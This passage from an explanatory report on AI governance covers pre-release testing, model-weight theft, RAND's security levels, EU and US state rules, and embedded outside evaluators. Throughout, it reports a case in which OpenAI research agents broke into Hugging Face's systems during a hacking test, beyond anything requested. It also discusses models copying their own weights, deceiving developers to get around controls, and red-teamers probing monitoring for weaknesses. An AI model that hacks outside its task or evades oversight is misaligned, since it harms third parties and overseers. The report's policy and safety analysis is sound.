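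Some of these omissions are hard for any developer to avoid when testing a model's maximum ability, because the test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But a monitor that only watches the agents and alerts staff would not have affected the results. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the requirement also covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

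The immediate consequences were limited, as Booth observed, though he added that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no reason to destroy Hugging Face's systems or shut down its service. The company lost private data and had to repair its defences, which is serious for a business but far from the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about extreme risks.

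## Theft of model weights before release

OpenAI ended its models' involvement in the Hugging Face break-in by shutting them down, which it could do because they ran on its own computers. Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer cannot shut that copy down.

Shutting a model down does not remove the risk of theft because, as METR noted, the weights remain a target. The company has to guard them until it has found and deleted every copy. OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint when it shut down its research model.

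Deleting the original weights after a theft does not stop the thief from using the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, found that to use a stolen model, a thief would need only its architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million, which at that rate would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief could also run the model without any filters or monitoring.

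### Theft, trade secrets and imitation

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights to computers outside the developer's control. The thief could be a criminal, a foreign government or an employee. If a model copied its own weights out of the company, the developer would be in much the same position, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats that possibility as a form of insider threat. Theft and self-copying can both happen during training, and Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that "theft is feasible before deployment".

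Someone who steals trade secrets gets the company's methods but still has to train a model. The talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Methods are harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep in a few places and watch. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

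An intruder with a stolen password might use a model on the developer's computers without copying it. This can do serious harm, but the developer can cancel the password and may have a record of the intruder's requests.

Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires many answers, so it normally begins once outsiders can query the model. Pre-release tests take place before then, so distillation is a poor example of harm that they come too late to prevent.

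### How fast LLaMA spread

The best-known loss of weights is the LLaMA leak of early 2023, when people with permission to hold the weights of Meta's model posted them online within about a week. RAND calls the leak irreversible and counts a model from the French company Mistral as a second, more debatable case.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change the model cheaply, as the following weeks showed. In March, Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues note that the resulting model, Alpaca, fell short of ChatGPT. The team later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed online.

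The leak shows how quickly copies spread, but it happened after the weights had been released to researchers. A test before that release would have been in time.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere to work out what it would take to prevent the theft of a model's weights. It listed 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND then defined five levels of security, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

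| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
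| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can carry out more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but for Level 5 it requires only that this claim be plausible. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

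The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the only connection out of the building carries 1 megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time. The same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens a second of ordinary answers, at four bytes each. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering it extremely useful and others thinking it was ineffective and would get in the way of legitimate work.

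RAND thought that within about a year companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people use them. It said that defences against the most capable attackers, which it called Level 5, could take much longer, for example five years. In 2024 it considered Level 5 not yet possible, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

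RAND judged that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the strongest attackers, and a model on sale has to be reachable by customers. An unreleased model could be easier to protect, because its developer could in principle keep it on an isolated network. But the developer would then have to do without the internet in training and internal use, which is a considerable drawback when staff want the model to browse websites and work with outside software.

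### What developers promised in 2026

By December 2025, 11 of the 12 company safety policies that METR compared had provisions on securing weights. Under OpenAI's policy, if a model reaches the level of danger the company calls High, OpenAI must have suitable security controls against theft in place during development, without waiting for a release test. Safeguards against misuse by customers only have to be ready by deployment.

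Anthropic's current policy is more specific about which attackers it covers. The company promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. In 2024 it said it planned to meet this standard by giving staff only temporary access to weights, requiring another person's approval for that access, and planting fake weights to detect intruders. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop insider threats, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of Level 3.

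In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with Level 4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone. It has committed instead to what it calls "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched the first projects by April 2026.

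Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, concluded that Anthropic had kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments to future ones. They sympathized with its reason, that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. They also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said that security such as Level 5 was not yet possible. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk similarly said that the leading companies were not protected against a state that made them a priority target.

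Attackers have been getting better tools. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, found that models' hacking ability led to more of the report's changes than any other subject did, including changes to the appendix on weight security. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that weaker groups can't carry out certain kinds of attack. If AI models make those attacks easier, a company will need stronger defences against the same groups.

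### The record of thefts

As far as is publicly known, nobody has confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights before its release. If a thief had posted such weights online, as LLaMA's users did, people would have noticed quickly, so thefts of that kind have probably been rare or absent.

The absence of known leaks is much weaker evidence about spying by governments, which would have every reason to keep a stolen model secret. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

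The case for taking theft seriously rests mainly on attacks against other well-defended organisations. RAND lists successful attacks on Google, Microsoft, American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. A breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. These cases show that capable attackers can get into organisations that spend heavily on security, but not how often anyone has tried to steal the weights of an unreleased model.

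### Building security before it is needed

Strong security takes years to build, while a model may gain a dangerous ability during a single training run, so a developer that wants to be ready has to start before it has a dangerous model to test. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, made this point when RAND published an interim version. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he said his main concern was what models would be able to do within two years, rather than what they could do then.

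Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main example of a company that needs such protection is one close to automating its own AI research. Its models would then be most valuable for internal use, so a thief would have little reason to wait for a release.

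The draft concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place. Companies would have to build special facilities, and chip makers need years to add security features to a new design. Existing hardware has gaps. For instance, the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. The task force wants companies to do this work now, so that they could switch to full Level 5 protection within six months of deciding to.

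This kind of preparation makes the forecasting problem easier. A company that has already built the facilities needs to foresee a dangerous ability about six months ahead instead of several years, though six months is still longer than many training runs.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example of a 120-day run needs six months to put its strongest security in place. If the ability grows smoothly, the checkpoint test on day 90 gives 30 days' warning, and the developer would have to pause for about five months or finish the run with weaker protection. If the ability appears abruptly on day 99, the developer finds it on day 120, when the dangerous weights already exist. Pausing no longer helps, so the developer must delete those weights or leave them under weaker protection for six months. It can avoid this choice only by having the security in place before the run, based on a forecast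 or on tests of its previous model.

Anthropic's experience shows how uncertain such warnings are. When it dropped its sixfold safety margin in 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, so its reassurance depended partly on abilities not appearing abruptly. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

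A developer could avoid relying on forecasts by giving every model the strongest protection from the start, but this would be expensive and would slow research on many models that turn out to be harmless. The task force's draft, for example, would require all the systems that use a protected model's weights to be in one building, or staff to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training a model across several sites. RAND suggested a less demanding default, in which a company might protect potentially risky models until it has assessed them.

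### What an early test can do about theft

Testing a model does not prevent the theft of its weights, so one could object that theft is a problem for the security team. A developer with poor security can lose its weights even if it tests them often.

But few companies will pay for the strongest protection without evidence that they need it, which a test result can provide. Most of the policies that METR compared use tests to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, and require stronger security from that level. If a company tests only before release, it may learn that it needs stronger security months after the weights became worth stealing. Testing during training can show this earlier.

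Some measures are quick enough to be useful even then. If the developer already has an isolated network, it can move the weights there, cancel most employees' access and delete checkpoints it no longer needs. It can also stop the training run before the model improves further. These measures would shorten the time during which theft is easy, but they would not recover a copy that had already been stolen.

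Early tests matter most for models that their developers never intend to release. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was stronger than its public ones. The company said it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it has no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief could copy the weights of any of them, and the company could learn whether they needed stronger protection only by testing them during development.

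## Rules that apply before release

A company's safety policy can require tests and security even for models the company never plans to release, but the company can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Laws are harder to change. How early a legal duty applies in a model's development depends on its trigger, which may be the start of training, the amount of compute, a test result, internal use or release.

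| Rule | Trigger before release | What the developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on training, protection of weights and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP, for a model bound for the market | Notify the European Commission, assess risks, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
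| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Points in development that the company chooses | Run lighter tests, then a full assessment before release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; internal use | Publish a safety framework, report on risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |
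| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A test result at the "Critical" level | Put safeguards in place during development | Being rewritten |

Only the company policy has a test result as its trigger. Lawmakers have preferred to use compute, which a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can check without running the model.

### The American reporting order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied earlier in a model's development than the other rules. A company had to report to the government once it showed that it intended to develop a model above the compute threshold. Its reports had to cover planned and current training, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of any red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

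The order was meant to give the government advance notice of AI developments, and it did not set a level of danger at which a company had to stop training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and METR responded with suggestions on red-teaming and security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

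Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, also thought regulation should begin with reporting. They drew on workshops held in the summer of 2023, to which Microsoft and OpenAI staff contributed technical advice. (Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board.) They considered mandatory release tests premature because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. Developers could first report the tests they were already running, and regulators could later turn the better ones into requirements. Toner and Fist thought that rules against theft of model weights, which would apply before release, were closer to ready than release tests because existing software security standards would largely carry over.

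They also expected problems with compute thresholds. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer facing strict duties above a certain number of operations might likewise choose a way of counting that keeps its total below the threshold. A new training method might also need fewer operations.

Developers have already used better methods to train capable models with less compute than a legal threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers more of them.

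### What Europe requires before a sale

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so notice can be due before training ends.

Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The risks they must assess include those from development as well as from sale and use. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

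The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. Signatories run lighter tests during development at points they define themselves, for example by time, compute or stage of training. They complete a full assessment and send the Commission a report by the time the model goes on the market.

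The Code also requires companies to define tiers of risk in advance, including, according to a passage quoted by METR, at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the European and Californian rules, defines the top tier for hacking as a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. This definition gives testers something specific to look for, though it does not help anyone forecast when a model will reach the tier.

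### A model that never goes on sale

Constantin reported in August 2026 that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before that point. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model, so the exemption arguably covered it for as long as it existed.

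The Act can also be read differently. According to one of its recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles but not to override clear ones, so this sentence supports covering the research model but does not settle the question.

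Another argument rests on the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Under them, a model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts, and anything the same developer later builds from that run counts as part of the same model. The research model differed from GPT-5.6 Sol mainly in its later training, so the two may have shared a pre-training run. The argument works only if they did, because the guidelines would then count the research model as a version of a product already on sale.

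The incident might be reportable in either case, because Sol was also involved. The Code gives signatories five days to send a first report after they learn that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, so if the Code applied, the first report was due by 25 July.

The gap is widest for a model that has its own pre-training run, stays inside the company and never contributes to a product. It exists because European product law regulates goods on the EU's market and tries to leave research alone. That is sensible for a university laboratory, but it means that a leading AI company could have fewer legal duties for a dangerous model if it keeps the model private.

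### California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closer to filling this gap because some of its duties do not depend on a sale. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the danger that a model in internal use might get around human oversight.

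Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, a protection METR had asked for in January 2025. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards. The state can act against a company that breaks its published rules, but the law does not say how strict those rules have to be. OpenAI says the risk assessments in its framework apply to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" when the concern is a model circumventing oversight. That description does not clearly cover an employee's misuse of an unreleased model.

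The law's rules on incidents are narrower still. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A spy could therefore copy an unreleased model without the company having to report it as a theft. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it might still qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies.

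New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The amended law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

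### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI introduced reviews between stages in November 2026. A separate checkpoint applies when staff want to use a model for real work, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

Companies had not always finished outside safety tests before using their models widely in-house. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that its outside tests had finished only after broad internal use had begun. Another said that it had completed outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before such use, but not all its other outside tests. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, relied on the companies' own answers.

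A review before internal use would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the research model was still being tested and only a few employees used it. At that stage OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. The automatic shutdown failed in September, but a central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

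OpenAI conducts these reviews itself and can change the requirements. Each review also depends on the evidence from the stage before it. If a monitor misses what a model does during research, the people deciding whether to give it to staff may think it better behaved than it is. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

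### Outside evaluators with inside access

Evaluators who work inside a company do not have to wait for a model to reach a particular stage. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. It reasoned that outsiders could examine information too sensitive to publish and then tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

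The team has six members, who use company equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

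The new terms are considerably better than earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to work from the internal version of that report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no cuts. In METR's pilot with several companies that spring, participants could leave without any public announcement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that its staff had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

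Access of this kind has already led to a disagreement about a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a policy is triggered by a test result, someone has to decide what the result means, and a company that would have to pay for the next safeguard has a reason to decide slowly.

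Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had been unable to discuss. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the conclusions harder to judge without seeing that evidence.

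OpenAI began a similar programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors, and sets rules for conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask for delays in publication.

### The case for release as the main checkpoint

The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the most demanding test at release, because far more people can use a model once it is public. Suppose one person in a million would try to use a model to make a weapon. There is about a 0.5 percent chance that a group of 5,000 employees includes even one such person, while 100 million users would include about 100. Employees are also easier to identify and supervise.

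This calculation does not work for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, which depends more on how much work the model does and what it can access. If one in ten million of OpenAI's internal interactions with coding agents led to a serious action that nobody had requested, the company could expect several such actions before any customer used the model.

A release test can also examine the finished product. ChatGPT's instructions and software can make OpenAI's models far less likely to attack infrastructure, so a test of a bare checkpoint would greatly overestimate that risk when ordinary customers use the product. Testing the checkpoint may still be the right way to assess the risk from a stolen model or one in training. Some risks are difficult to test even at release. OpenAI thinks it can deal with influence campaigns better by monitoring use after deployment than by evaluating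 the model beforehand.

Release is also easy to identify. Everyone can see when a company starts selling a model, and a regulator can ask for the test report from before that date. Internal use begins gradually, perhaps with three researchers and later with the whole engineering staff. California requires a company to review risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside, but the company decides, at least at first, when its use has become extensive.

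Earlier duties are more burdensome because they apply to every serious experiment, including many models that the company will abandon. Toner and Fist warned that such burdens could lead developers to design systems that fall outside the rules. Earlier duties also require companies to show secret work to more people, who then become targets for attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive, but an attack on an evaluator with access to unreleased models could do more harm.

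The release test has practical problems too, however. Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks, often through one slow connection shared with other testers. Serious tests of hacking can require flaws that nobody has published, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan attributed much of the difficulty to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Starting earlier would at least give testers more time, and a company would be under less pressure to ignore a bad result than it is a few days before a launch.

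### Defences outside the company

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that safety efforts should concentrate on the model. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the danger depends heavily on how people deploy a model and on what defences it meets. A model cannot distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the harmful part may be a link or attachment added later. An email provider's filters can scan that link or attachment. Software companies can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own programs before attackers exploit them.

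On this view, a score on a dangerous task is an incomplete measure of risk, whether it comes from day 90 of training or the week before release. Society would gain more from better filters, faster software repairs and stronger public institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that rules meant to limit powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

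The Hugging Face break-in supports part of their argument, because Hugging Face's own defences contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Strong defences give a target some protection against any attacker, including those that a better test at OpenAI would not have stopped.

But the agents broke into Hugging Face first, and no one had chosen to deploy them against it. People who want earlier checks, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, can accept that defences matter and still point out that the public cannot prepare for a model it has never heard of. Software companies can repair flaws faster if they are warned that a model has learned to find them, and the developer can only warn them if it has tested the model. The argument for early checks is stronger for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing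 a program.
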